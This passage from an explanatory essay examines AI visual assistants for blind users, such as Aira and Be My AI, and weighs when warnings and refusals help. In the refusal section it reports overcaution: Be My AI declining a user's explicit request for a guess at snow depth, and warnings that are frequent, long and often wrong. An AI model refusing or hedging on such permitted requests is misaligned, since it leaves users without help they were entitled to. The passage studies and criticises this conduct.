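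The interpreter sends back a reply that confirms or clarifies the description. Aira presents this as a remedy for hallucinations and for cases where the model refuses to interpret sensitive information. The interpreter can therefore read what the model refused to, if the user is willing to let a stranger see the letter or medicine.

An interpreter who receives only the photograph has the same blurred label as the model, but on a live call the interpreter can ask the user to turn the bottle. Xie, Yu and colleagues (2024) interviewed 14 Be My AI users for *Emerging Practices for Large Multimodal Model (LMM) Assistance*. Eight of them found human video help better for tasks that need continuous feedback. One woman called a volunteer to help adjust her thermostat. The volunteer read the setting as 69 and guided her as she turned the dial to 71.

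Aira has since worked with Google DeepMind on an AI interpreter for live video. Double Tap's *AI with a Human Touch* reports that a human interpreter can take over a call at any time, and that Aira intends the AI for short tasks, such as checking the colour of clothes, and leaves complex navigation to people. Google DeepMind's *Project Astra* page describes trials of the prototype with live professional oversight. Semafor's *How AI is making assistance for the visually impaired more accessible* (2026) reported that Aira's AI was also available through Meta's smart glasses by May 2026.

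### When do warnings and refusals help?

The best argument for warnings and refusals is that many users can't detect an error any other way. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) cites research showing that some blind users regard AI as more authoritative than it is. After a refusal, the user at least knows to look for another source.

The cost rule's 20-point penalty for having no answer about the medicine assumes that a neighbour or pharmacist can help, but some users have no other source. For someone alone at night who needs the medicine soon, the penalty might be 200. Even a plain answer with a 10% chance of error, at 100 points, would then have a lower penalty than declining. Guessing still isn't safe, but one refusal policy can't suit everyone.

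An assistant that refuses to answer can also ignore the user's own judgment. One participant in *Say It My Way* asked Be My AI, "If you were to guess, how deep is the snow?" The app tended to avoid such estimates, even though he had asked only for a guess. In the two-week diary study, refusals also did little to prevent errors.

If an assistant warns often and many of its warnings are wrong, users have good reason to start ignoring them. With the checker assumed in the previous section, 36% of flagged claims were true. Chen and colleagues' sessions lasted only 90 minutes, too short to measure whether users start ignoring warnings. Alharbi and colleagues' participants disagreed about confidence ratings. Some thought a low rating would save them time by letting them know they needed a sighted reader, and one doubted that an app could rate its own accuracy without the original document to compare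 against. Another, who said "Either it's working or it's not working," wanted no explanation at all.

Length matters too. Be My AI's replies in the diaries had a median of 160 words, compared with 10 for the users' messages, and a general disclaimer would make them longer without identifying the doubtful part. A participant searching for her television remote wanted the app to say only that the remote wasn't in the picture, so she could take the next one sooner.

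These complaints are a reason to keep warnings short, tie them to a particular claim, and follow them with something the user can do. For the medicine label, the assistant could reply, "I can't tell whether the strength is 100 or 200 milligrams. Could you turn the bottle slightly to the left, or should I call someone to read it?" If neither works, it should still report both readings and advise against taking a dose based on either, because a pharmacist on the phone may be able to confirm the strength from the prescription.
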